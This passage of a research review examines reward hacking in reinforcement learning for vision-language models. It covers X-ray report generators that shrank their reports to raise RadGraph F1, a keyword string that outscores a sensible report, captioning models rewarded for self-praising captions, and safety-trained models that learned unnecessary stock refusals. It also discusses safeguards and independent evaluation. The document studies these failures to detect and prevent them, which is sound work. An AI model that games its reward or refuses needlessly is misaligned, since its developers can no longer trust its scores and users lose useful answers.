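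The proposed remedy, SPIDEr, gives equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr, so the reward also depends on wording. Raters judged captions of 492 images and could mark a caption "bad" for obviously inventing an object or for missing the main subject. They accepted 38% of the captions from the model trained only by imitation. The SPIDEr model beat one trained on a mixture of older wording-based scores by 4 percentage points, although the other model did better on all of those scores. The raters did not grade captions from the model trained on SPICE alone, so the judgment of those captions is based on examples.

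### A graph reward for X-ray reports

Radiology provides the fullest test of a graph reward on prose. Chest X-ray reports are short and contain definite claims, and the public MIMIC-CXR dataset has about 228,000 reports with their images. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) presents a reward based on RadGraph, a dataset of 500 of these reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. An entity is either a part of the anatomy, such as "lung", or an observation, such as "effusion" (a build-up of fluid). A language model fine-tuned on this data extracts the same kind of graph from new reports. RadGraph F1 compares the graph of a generated report with that of the radiologist's report, counting the entities and relations that match.

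Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared this score with three other rewards in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. They started from RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on over a million X-ray examples, and trained it with GRPO using eight reports per image.

- BERTScore compares the words of two reports by their embeddings.
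- GLEU compares short sequences of words.
- RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore, a similar word-sequence score and a comparison of the diseases that the two reports mention. Its developers chose the combination to agree with radiologists.

The table's third column shows agreement on 14 labels for common findings. GREEN is a score from a language model that checks for matching findings and clinically significant errors, and it was not part of any reward.

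| Reward | RadGraph F1 | F1 of finding labels | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

With RadGraph F1 as the reward, the reports shrank to less than half their length and every other measure got worse. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. Yet the other three rewards all produced a higher RadGraph F1 than training on RadGraph F1 itself. This may be partly because training used the "complete" variant of the score, while the evaluation, according to the paper's appendix, used the "partial" one. Apart from that mismatch, the policy seems to have gained a little reward by writing short reports and never learned to get the larger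 gain from writing better ones.

It is not obvious why the reports became short, because at an F1 of 0.2 an item is worth adding if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of matching. Perhaps most of the dropped sentences had a lower chance than that, since the complete variant accepts fewer matches. Gundersen and colleagues do not examine the cause.

The RadCliQ model avoided the problem, presumably because a report of a few stock phrases can't score well on every part of the metric. Its GREEN score rose from 29.1 to 32.7. GREEN tends to favour longer reports, but the model's reports became 17% shorter, so the gain did not come from extra length. The BERTScore and GLEU models scored slightly higher on GREEN than the RadCliQ model, and Gundersen and colleagues suspect that length helped. Length could explain that lead, but not the two models' gain over the original model, whose reports were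 just as long.

It is less clear that the graph contributed anything. GLEU contains no medical knowledge, yet training on it raised RadGraph F1 almost as much as training on RadCliQ did. The experiment did not test RadCliQ without the graph, so it does not show how much the graph adds.

Even the composite reward may overstate progress. Gundersen and colleagues also used RadCliQ as the reward to train Qwen3-VL, a general model, without any fine-tuning on X-rays. It reached a RadGraph F1 of 22.5, against 19.0 for the fine-tuned RadVLM without reinforcement learning, but its GREEN score was lower, at 25.8 against 29.1. RadGraph F1 is part of the RadCliQ reward and GREEN is not, so some of what Qwen3-VL learned was probably the wording of the reports. GREEN, like the rewards, compares a generated report with a reference report, so none of these scores would drop if both reports missed something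 that the X-ray shows.

### A string of keywords that outscores a report

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the broken text that the RadGraph extractor tolerates. The reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a heart of normal size and intact bones. One candidate report gives the same findings in ordinary sentences. Another begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and continues this way about the heart and bones.

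The string of keywords gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.750, higher than the sensible report's 0.500. This is partly because the extractor picks out medical terms whether or not they form sentences. The matcher probably contributes too, since the sensible report has "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous" where the reference has "heart" and "bony", while the string repeats the reference's own words. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the reference in sequences of up to four words, ranks the two correctly, giving the sensible report 0.167 and the string 0.029.

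A policy has no access to the reference when it writes, so it could not copy its words this way. It could still predict many of them, because reports on healthy patients are very similar. Guo and colleagues use the string as an illustration and don't say that a trained model wrote it.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of the two scores. CheXpert F1 again measures agreement on labels for common findings.

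| Reward | BLEU-4 | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

BLEU-4 was clearly the better reward, and training on it also raised RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. But training on the RadGraph reward did no damage here. The model's BLEU-4 score rose slightly, and it would have fallen sharply if the model had learned to write strings of keywords.

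Gundersen and colleagues got a very different result with the same kind of reward. One possible reason is the KL penalty, whose weight was 0.01 in their run and between 0.05 and 0.12 in Guo and colleagues' main training. Guo and colleagues also reset the policy every three epochs to the saved version that scored best on validation images, using a score based mostly on wording measures. If the policy had begun to write keyword strings, the next reset would have undone that change. If the RadGraph run used these settings too, it shows only that the reward is tolerable when the policy can't move far.

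BLEU-4 only counts word sequences, but it often favors the same reports as CheXpert F1, which may explain why it improves medical accuracy. Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images and compared the advantages that the two scores would assign. The scores agreed on the sign of the advantage for 75.6% of reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards. They chose the same best report for 61.9% of images before and 78.2% after. Guo and colleagues conclude that good wording and correct diagnosis came to coincide during training. The agreement before training is good evidence that BLEU-4 usually provides a useful training signal. The increase is harder to interpret, because both percentages would also rise if the trained policy wrote four nearly identical reports and the scores tied.

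Radiologists use a limited set of phrases, so similar wording is a better sign of similar content in their reports than in descriptions of photographs. Rohrbach and colleagues' results with CIDEr are a reason not to rely on wording when judging captions.

Guo and colleagues also tried CheXpert F1 as a reward, but training collapsed early every time. They attribute this to the large spread of its scores within a group. That can't be the whole explanation, because their method, like ordinary GRPO, divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which removes differences in spread. Training may instead have collapsed because the score depends on a few labels and jumps when one of them changes.

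### Boxes and labels that suit the matcher

Exploits of the matcher are harder to notice, because the output can remain readable and even true. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained to locate objects and learned to draw boxes as small as a single pixel or as large as the whole image, depending on which raised the hit rate.

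A threshold on IoU can reward a model for drawing a box that is certain to be too wide when the object's location is uncertain. Suppose a horse is equally likely to be in either of two places, half a horse's width apart. A tight box around one place has an IoU of 1 if the guess is right and 0.33 if it is wrong, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 half the time. A wider box around both places has an IoU of 0.67 in either case, so it always passes and earns twice the reward on average.

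Graded credit removes the incentive in this example, since both boxes then have an expected IoU of 0.67. Gundersen and colleagues used such a reward in a separate experiment on finding abnormalities and parts of the anatomy in X-rays. They paired predicted and reference boxes with the Hungarian algorithm, gave each pair credit equal to its IoU, and counted any unpaired box, predicted or reference, as an error. They tested the model with a different metric, mean average precision at a threshold of 0.5.

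| Task | Fine-tuned (%) | With reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| Abnormalities | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Phrases from reports, first dataset | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| Phrases from reports, second dataset | 59.0 | 63.0 |

All four scores improved, so there is no sign that the policy exploited this reward during the 300 training steps. A policy that inflated its boxes would probably have lost precision for small abnormalities.

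Graded credit for labels worked badly in Chen and colleagues' experiment, probably because a label can be close to the right one in an embedding without conveying the same information. A box that overlaps the right one by two thirds still shows roughly where the horse is, but "on" can be close to "riding" without telling the reader that anyone is riding. If the policy did drift towards general predicates, as the figures suggest, it exploited the matcher without writing anything false, and a measure of hallucination would not have shown the loss of detail.

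### A verifier that looks for keywords

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards with deliberate weaknesses. Most experiments use questions about images, which a model should refuse if the request is dangerous and answer otherwise. They trained Qwen3-VL at four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO on 649 examples. They compared three rewards, each with more information than the one before.

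The outcome-only reward checks only whether the model refused. Refusing a dangerous request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5, so a policy maximizes its expected reward by refusing any request with more than a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. The reward is also the same for a useful answer and an empty one.

Another version adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer. The last version adds a check for visual evidence, and this part is a simple grounding reward. A large model listed the things visible in each training image in advance, with 19 entries on average. If $C$ is the set of content words in the reply, $E$ the list and $C_{\text{ref}}$ the content words of the reference answer, the check consists of a bonus $e$ and a penalty $h$:

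$$e = 1.5\,\sqrt{\frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}}, \qquad h = 2\,\frac{|C \setminus (C_{\text{ref}} \cup E)|}{|C|}.$$

The total reward includes a bonus of $0.5e$, which resembles recall, and a penalty of $0.8h$, which resembles a lack of precision, but both count words instead of claims. A reply that mentions 4 of the 19 things gains 0.34 points whatever it says about them. If half of a reply's content words are on neither list, it loses 0.8 points, even if everything it says is true. The penalty therefore discourages any wording that is not on the lists.

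Yao and colleagues evaluated the trained models' replies with a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image, question, risk label, reference answer and reply. Their reward hacking rate is the share of replies that this evaluator classified as hacking. The table shows this rate for the 320 test questions with a clear right decision.

| Reward | 2 billion (%) | 4 billion (%) | 8 billion (%) | 32 billion (%) |
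|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With the reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With the reference answer and keyword evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

At every size, the reference answer helped and adding the keyword check made results worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that an unreliable check of visual evidence is harmful because the policy can exploit it by naming things in the image without using them to answer.

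The differences are small. The 2.2-point difference at the smallest and largest sizes is seven replies out of 320, and the biggest difference, 3.4 points, is eleven. If the keyword check had no effect, it would still come out worse at all four sizes one time in sixteen by chance. On a larger test set that also includes ambiguous requests, the smallest model's rate was 36.7% with the keyword check and 30.6% without it, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

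Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with a judge model that takes the image as input and classifies the reply as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They take the two results together as evidence that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The judge experiment used questions about charts, not the safety questions, so the task changed along with the verifier. The judge and the evaluator were also the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, so a policy that learns what the judge accepts will score higher in the evaluation whether or not its replies have improved. And the judge replaced both the bonus and the penalty on unexpected words, so removing the penalty may account for some of the improvement.

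These results are also hard to apply to descriptions. The evaluator's instructions for the safety questions define hacking as ignoring the question, refusing unnecessarily, giving a stock refusal, being safe but unhelpful, or trying to appear safe. A reply could mention a dog that is not in the image without meeting this definition, so the study does not show that keyword checks increase hallucination. Testing that would require running both verifiers on the same descriptions and having people, or at least an unrelated model, count the unsupported claims.

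### Whether training creates new failures

A model that fails after reinforcement learning may have failed before it. Yao and colleagues propose a measure to separate the two cases, the newly rewarded failure rate. It is the hacking rate among only those questions where the reward function scores the trained model's reply higher than the fine-tuned model's:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\text{hacking} \;\big|\; r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big].$$

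Here $y_{\text{RL}}$ and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ are the replies after reinforcement learning and after fine-tuning alone. In several settings, including the smallest and largest models with the first two rewards, this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so the increases in reward were concentrated on bad replies.

Yao and colleagues read this as proof that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier reply was also a failure. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a harmless request in 40 words and the trained model refuses it in 10. The reward includes a small length penalty, so the second refusal scores higher and counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though both models refused.

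Direct comparisons are better evidence that training made these models worse. The evaluator, a model that played no part in the reward, also graded the replies to each question from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's replies scored 0.98 points lower on average after reinforcement learning, while its reward rose throughout training. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of replies scored lower than the fine-tuned model's reply to the same question.

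When the reward included the reference answer, the average score rose at every size, but 26% to 42% of individual replies still got worse. An average improvement in grounding could hide losses in the same way. For example, a captioning policy might invent fewer dogs but more benches, and a single hallucination rate would reflect only the net change.

Questions about charts gave a milder result. When the reward measured only the format of the answer, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy still rose slightly, to 1.1 times its starting value.

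### Model size and training algorithm

Larger models had lower hacking rates with all three rewards, but size did not compensate for a bad reward. The 32-billion-parameter model hacked on 18.3% of questions with the outcome-only reward, more than the 4-billion-parameter model did when the reward included the reference answer. Size may help partly because a larger model is less often unsure whether a request is dangerous, so it refuses less often as a precaution. The grounding equivalent would be a model that perceives images more accurately and so needs to guess less. But more accurate perception would not give a policy a reason to stop writing "on" if the matcher gives that word higher scores.

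Yao and colleagues used an extreme reward to compare three training algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. The reward is 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other reply that contains "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with deductions for long replies. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other replies but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes the clipping and the averaging over tokens.

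| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes tested |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes tested |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. If one reply in a group of eight earns 5 points and the others earn −1, that reply's advantage is 2.65 with GRPO and 6 with RLOO. But DAPO normally divides in the same way and still did as badly as RLOO at the smallest size, so division can't be the whole explanation.

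They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, but it could be the worse choice for grounding rewards. Their test reward has one enormous flaw, and GRPO shrinks its effect by dividing by the standard deviation. A grounding reward is more likely to have many small flaws, such as a parser that misreads the word "seated", and the same division can magnify those. The ranking also partly reflects speed, because GRPO raised its reward most slowly. Since a model can earn this reward only by refusing, a slower learner looks more robust after a fixed number of steps. With longer training, GRPO might have reached the same reward as the other algorithms.

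### Grounding against optimisation pressure

These cases are examples of over-optimisation. As training proceeds, the score from a flawed reward and performance on the true goal rise together at first, but then the score keeps rising while performance levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the standard curves for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The horizontal axis in such plots is usually based on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

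Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute this exploitation to lost information. A reward compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. Strong optimisation also moves the policy towards outputs unlike those used to test the evaluator, where the evaluator's errors are larger. This fits the RadGraph extractor, which was trained on radiologists' reports rather than lists of nouns.

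The survey also mentions a strict definition of reward hacking, in which optimising the reward must make the true goal worse, not just fail to improve it. If GREEN is taken as the measure of the true goal, Gundersen and colleagues' RadGraph run meets this definition. Guo and colleagues' run with a similar reward does not, at least by the measures they report. Their KL penalty was roughly ten times as strong, which would be expected to produce such a difference by keeping the policy from changing further while reward and quality were still rising together. But the two runs also differ in model, data and group size, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies the penalty alone.

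Yao and colleagues plot the reward and the judged quality during training. With the outcome-only reward, the gap between them widens steadily as the reward rises and the judged quality falls. In the nearest equivalent for descriptions, Tang and colleagues observed that caption correctness dropped late in training while a question-based reward kept rising.

For scene-graph rewards, the experiments discussed here give no such curve. They mostly compare finished models with their starting points, and they measure agreement with annotations, which is also what the rewards measure. These comparisons are not enough for R1-SGG, because without checking its surplus relations against the images, nobody can tell when in training, if ever, additional relations stopped being mostly true.

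## Safeguards and independent tests of grounding

A string of medical keywords can outscore a sensible report on RadGraph F1, but not on a measure that depends on word order. Including both measures in the reward gives the policy fewer ways to raise its score without writing better reports. Several safeguards of this kind make a reward harder to exploit, but a rising reward still doesn't show that grounding has improved.

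### Combining rewards that fail in different ways

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested combined rewards on the reverse task, generating images from text. They trained Janus-Pro, a 1-billion-parameter image generator, with three different rewards: a score that predicts human preference, an object detector that checks for the requested objects, and both together. GPT-4o then graded the images on WISE, a benchmark not used in the reward.

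| Reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Human preference | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Object detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Both | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| Both, with a penalty for artefacts | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Combining the rewards improved match and realism over each single reward, with little loss in visual appeal. But images from every run still contained distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects.

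To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with such faults. The preference score was higher for the clean picture in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and adding the two scores cannot reveal a fault that neither one detects.

Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for this fault alone. It comes from a vision-language model whose prompt they had tuned on about 200 labelled pictures. The reward favoured the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it raised realism more than any other change to the combined reward. Aesthetic quality fell, which they attribute to less exaggerated colours. This approach works only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

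The same reasoning applies to captions. Suppose a reward sums question-answering accuracy and an object F1 score based on COCO's 80 categories. Neither part would penalise the invented tree in caption C, because COCO has no tree category and the questions are about things in the image. Checking each claim in the caption against the image would help more than adding a third score that also misses such errors.

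### A perceptual check as a gate

When a reward is a weighted sum, a gain on one part can offset a loss on another. A gate prevents this by giving the rest of the reward only if one check passes.

PEARL, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, uses a gate of this kind for questions about images, mostly in mathematics. The researchers had found that ordinary GRPO reduced a model's reasoning errors but left its errors in reading the image almost unchanged. They had GPT-4.1 turn each training problem into a checklist of simple questions about the image, such as a count or a label. The policy answers the checklist five times, and the average share of correct answers is $\bar{R}_p$. If it is zero, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, the advantage $\hat{A}_r$ of each answer to the main problem becomes

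$$\hat{A}_r \cdot \min(\bar{R}_p,\ 0.5).$$

The gate closes only if every answer is wrong. With four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 opens it, although the update then has only a twentieth of its ordinary weight. The weight reduces learning from images that the model reads badly, but it is the same for all answers to a problem, so it doesn't separate a well-grounded answer from a lucky guess about the same image.

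PEARL uses the checklist as a gate and also rewards correct answers to it. The researchers added the parts one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks (%) | LogicVista (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| With a reward for the checklist | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| With filtering of uninformative examples and no KL penalty | 46.7 | 54.0 |
| With the gate and the weighting | 47.9 | 51.9 |

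The last step added 1.2 points on average but lowered the score on LogicVista by about eight questions out of 400. The gate also seems to depend on the bonus. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues set the weight of the checklist reward to zero, which should leave the gate in place, the average was only 44.8%. Changing that weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score by 1.7 points, more than the gate added, so careful tuning could account for a difference of this size.

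None of these benchmarks tests descriptions. In a captioning reward, a gate could give zero to any caption with an unsupported object and F1 to the rest. Captions A, B and C would then score 0, 0.57 and 0, and caption B, which F1 alone ranks last, would have an advantage of 1.41. However, if the verifier wrongly rejected an object, the caption would score zero, just as it would for a hallucination. A true caption that mentioned the saddle would also score zero if the check relied on the annotators' list. If every caption in a group contained an error, the policy would learn nothing from that group. Short captions would pass the gate most easily.

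### Length limits

Limits on length need a minimum as well as a maximum. Ye and colleagues, who reward the precision of claims along with other qualities, found that without a length penalty their trained model wrote shorter captions than the original model. An upper limit alone did not prevent this. They got better results by withholding reward from captions that were too short or too long relative to the reference.

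The best upper limit on caption length depended on the test, so a limit chosen to suit one test may raise or lower scores on another. The researchers kept the lower limit at half the reference's length and raised the upper limit from one to six times the reference's length. Longer captions generally did better on CaptionQA, which tests whether a caption contains the answers to set questions, and on DCScore, which measures correct and complete detail. They did worse on CapArena, where a judge model chooses between two captions.

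Counting claims instead of words is another option. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty depends on the ratio $\rho$ of claims in the caption to claims in the reference:

$$\Omega = \eta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\max(0, \rho - \tau)}{\kappa}\right).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 1.5, $\kappa$ is 1 and the maximum penalty $\eta$ is 0.2. A caption with twice as many claims as the reference loses 0.1, and one with 2.5 times as many loses 0.2. Claims beyond that add no further penalty, so a caption with five times as many also loses 0.2. The cap keeps training stable, but the rest of the reward has to discourage very long captions.

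Examples from two other tasks show that a limit on output has to cover both extra guesses and text beyond a length cap. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that learned to list many emotion words, because the score ignored synonyms and each extra word was another chance to match. A caption matcher that accepts several names for one object has the same weakness. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrites search queries had a fixed length cap, and the reward scored only the text before the cut-off. Text after the cut-off did not lower the reward, so the developers had to penalise outputs that exceeded the cap.

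A length limit does not separate true details from false ones. *AVSCap* (2026) gives full credit for length to any video caption within a wide range of lengths, up to 2,048 tokens, and describes this only as a coarse check against very short or repetitive output.

### Signals that carry no reward

Metrics that don't affect the reward can show how the policy is earning it. During SceneGraphVLM's training, Makarov and colleagues logged five metrics with zero reward weight: the number of objects, the number of relations, the share of graphs without relations, the share of invalid relations, and whether the answer had the required tags. With similar logs, researchers would see the surplus relations of R1-SGG or the shrinking X-ray reports during training. Yao and colleagues' rate of newly rewarded failures can serve the same purpose, though it needs a judge.

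Detecting other exploits requires different counts. For example, a drift towards general predicates would leave the number of relations unchanged but raise the share that use "on". Counts also don't measure whether the additional relations are true, so they are mainly useful for deciding when to inspect the outputs.

Makarov and colleagues still chose the final version of the model by its average reward, measured every 100 steps. If a policy has begun to exploit its reward, this rule selects the version that exploits it most. Choosing by a held-out measure would be safer, but the final evaluation would then need a different measure, because the choice favours versions that happen to do well on the first.

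### Why the reward's own scorer cannot settle the matter

A policy can raise its score by writing better descriptions or by exploiting errors in the parser, matcher or judge that scores them. If the same program also runs the final test, the results won't show which happened. Distinguishing the two requires metrics not used in training, human raters who look at the images, measurements of description length and coverage, a second dataset and repeated training runs.

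As a baseline in *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained small captioning models with a judge that compared each caption with a reference and graded it from 0 to 10. The models earned high rewards for captions that consisted mostly of self-praise, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." But when GPT-4.1 compared the 3-billion-parameter model's captions with those of the untrained model, it preferred the trained model's only 7.8% of the time.

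Huang and colleagues' own method replaces the single grade with yes-or-no criteria for each image. Five models describe the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes criteria for points on which at least three agree and the policy's caption falls short. In a blind ranking, GPT-5.4 placed the resulting 7-billion-parameter model first most often and gave it the lowest hallucination penalty. Their model still ranked highest when they repeated the test with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges. GPT-5 was one of the five models whose captions shaped the reward, so it may favour captions like its own. Claude's agreement is more informative because its captions were not used.

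At least one measure should use the image or a separate set of annotations, because a new judge is not an independent test if it relies on the same reference data as the reward. A second parser with the same reference would still count the saddle as an error. Gundersen and colleagues kept GREEN out of their rewards, but it depends on the same radiologists' reports.

### Checks by people

People can look at the image, but the result depends on what they are asked to do. In the human evaluation for *VCap*, annotators saw only errors that a judge model had flagged and an automatic filter had let through. Only 44% of the statements flagged as false survived both the filter and the annotators. The judge flagged the fewest statements for VCap, with 993 against 1,429 for Seed 2.0 Pro. But the share that survived ranged from 31% to 54% across models, so Seed 2.0 Pro ended up with slightly fewer false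 statements than VCap.

The annotators ranked VCap's captions best overall, with an average rank of 2.27 out of five, mainly because the captions omitted less. The reward gave them a better average rank of 1.46. A gap in this direction would be expected if the policy had partly learned the reward's biases, but it isn't proof, because the reward also overrated Seed 2.0 Pro, which had not been trained on it.

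Preference ratings are a poor substitute for checking claims. In the human study for *MONET* (2026), a dataset of captioned images, annotators compared captions from five sources on 5,000 images, and the models that wrote longer captions ranked higher. Those models may also have been more accurate, but preference scores alone can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. The recruited experts who ranked Huang and colleagues' model first also compared whole captions, so their ranking is better evidence of general quality than of grounding.

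A better test of grounding would split a random sample of captions into claims and have annotators mark each claim as true, false or impossible to tell, without knowing which model wrote the caption. About 290 captions from each model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of captions with a false statement, at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting several votes on each image doesn't replace testing more images. The 78% preference for Hu and colleagues' model is based on 500 votes by five volunteers on only 100 images. The margin of error would be about 4 points if all the votes were independent, but 8 if the volunteers always agreed with one another.

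R1-SGG's scores do not measure how many of the unmatched relations are true. Estimating this would take only a modest effort, since checking 50 images at about 20 relations per image would cover 1,000 relations, which is enough for an estimate.

### Length and coverage beside precision

Precision alone does not show how many true and false claims a caption makes. A caption with 10 claims at 90% precision makes nine true claims and one false one, while a caption with 20 claims at 85% precision makes 17 true claims and three false ones. Which is better depends on the use, so an evaluation should report precision, coverage, length and the number of false claims per caption.

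Comparing captions of equal length is another way to check whether a higher score comes only from writing more. Huang and colleagues asked models to describe images within limits of 100 to 600 words and tested how many questions could be answered from the captions. At 100 words, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher than the model it started from. Extra length can't explain this gain, but the test, like others based on questions, gives little information about whether captions mention objects that aren't in the image.

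### Another dataset: the case of R1-SGG

Testing on a second dataset can show whether a model has learned to describe images or to imitate one group of annotators. R1-SGG transferred poorly between VG150 and PSG when the prompts listed the allowed categories. Chen and colleagues also ran the tests without those lists. The table gives relation recall for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training on VG150 | With category lists: VG150 / PSG (%) | Without lists: VG150 / PSG (%) |
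|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 / 3.18 | 0.61 / 1.96 |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.62 / 3.03 | 8.94 / 3.87 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 23.75 / 9.10 | 22.73 / 7.51 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.34 / 13.83 | 16.33 / 6.16 |

With category lists, the version without fine-tuning scores 5.4 points lower than the fine-tuned version on VG150 but 4.7 points higher on PSG. Anyone who tested only on VG150 would choose the model that transfers worse. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that fine-tuning limits transfer.

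Without category lists in the prompt, however, the fine-tuned version is slightly ahead on PSG too. Much of the other version's advantage therefore seems to come from using PSG's labels when the prompt supplies them, a useful skill that has more to do with vocabulary than perception. Its advantage in detecting objects on PSG is more robust. Even without the lists, its average precision is 18.1%, compared with 14.6% for the fine-tuned version.

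Some of what the model learned from the VG150 reward clearly carried over to PSG. With category lists, reinforcement learning alone on VG150 raised recall on PSG from 3.18% to 13.83%, while the same training on PSG itself raised it to 37.00%. Training on VG150 produced about a third of the gain from training on PSG, although part of that third came from better formatting, since 38% of the untrained model's outputs on PSG were unusable. The other two thirds must come partly from learning PSG's conventions about which relations to mention and what to call them.

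A model that has learned VG150's annotation conventions may describe a PSG image accurately and still match few of the image's annotations. A low score on a second dataset is therefore not evidence of hallucination. Comparing scores across datasets can reveal dependence on one dataset's conventions, but finding false statements requires checking the model's output against the image.

The second dataset should also contain new images. Because PSG and VG150 draw on the same photographs, some PSG test images may have been in R1-SGG's training data. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by excluding its training videos from every benchmark it uses.

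### Several training runs

Reinforcement learning uses randomly ordered examples and outputs sampled randomly from the policy, so two training runs with the same reward produce different models. A larger test set makes one model's score more precise, but measuring the variation between runs requires repeating the training with different random seeds.

Many comparisons of grounding rewards rest on single runs and differences of one or two points, including Chen and colleagues' comparison of Hard Recall with its relaxed version. Suppose three runs with a new reward change F1 by 2.0, 0.5 and −0.4 points compared with the old reward. The average gain is 0.7 points, but its standard error is also 0.7, so the new reward may have no effect at all. If a paper reported only the first run, the new reward would look clearly better.

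Limited compute is one reason papers do not run more experiments. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* did not search systematically for the best settings because each reward required calls to a 235-billion-parameter model. Where repeating every experiment would take too much compute, running the main comparison three times with a smaller model would at least show how large a difference must be to exceed the variation between runs.
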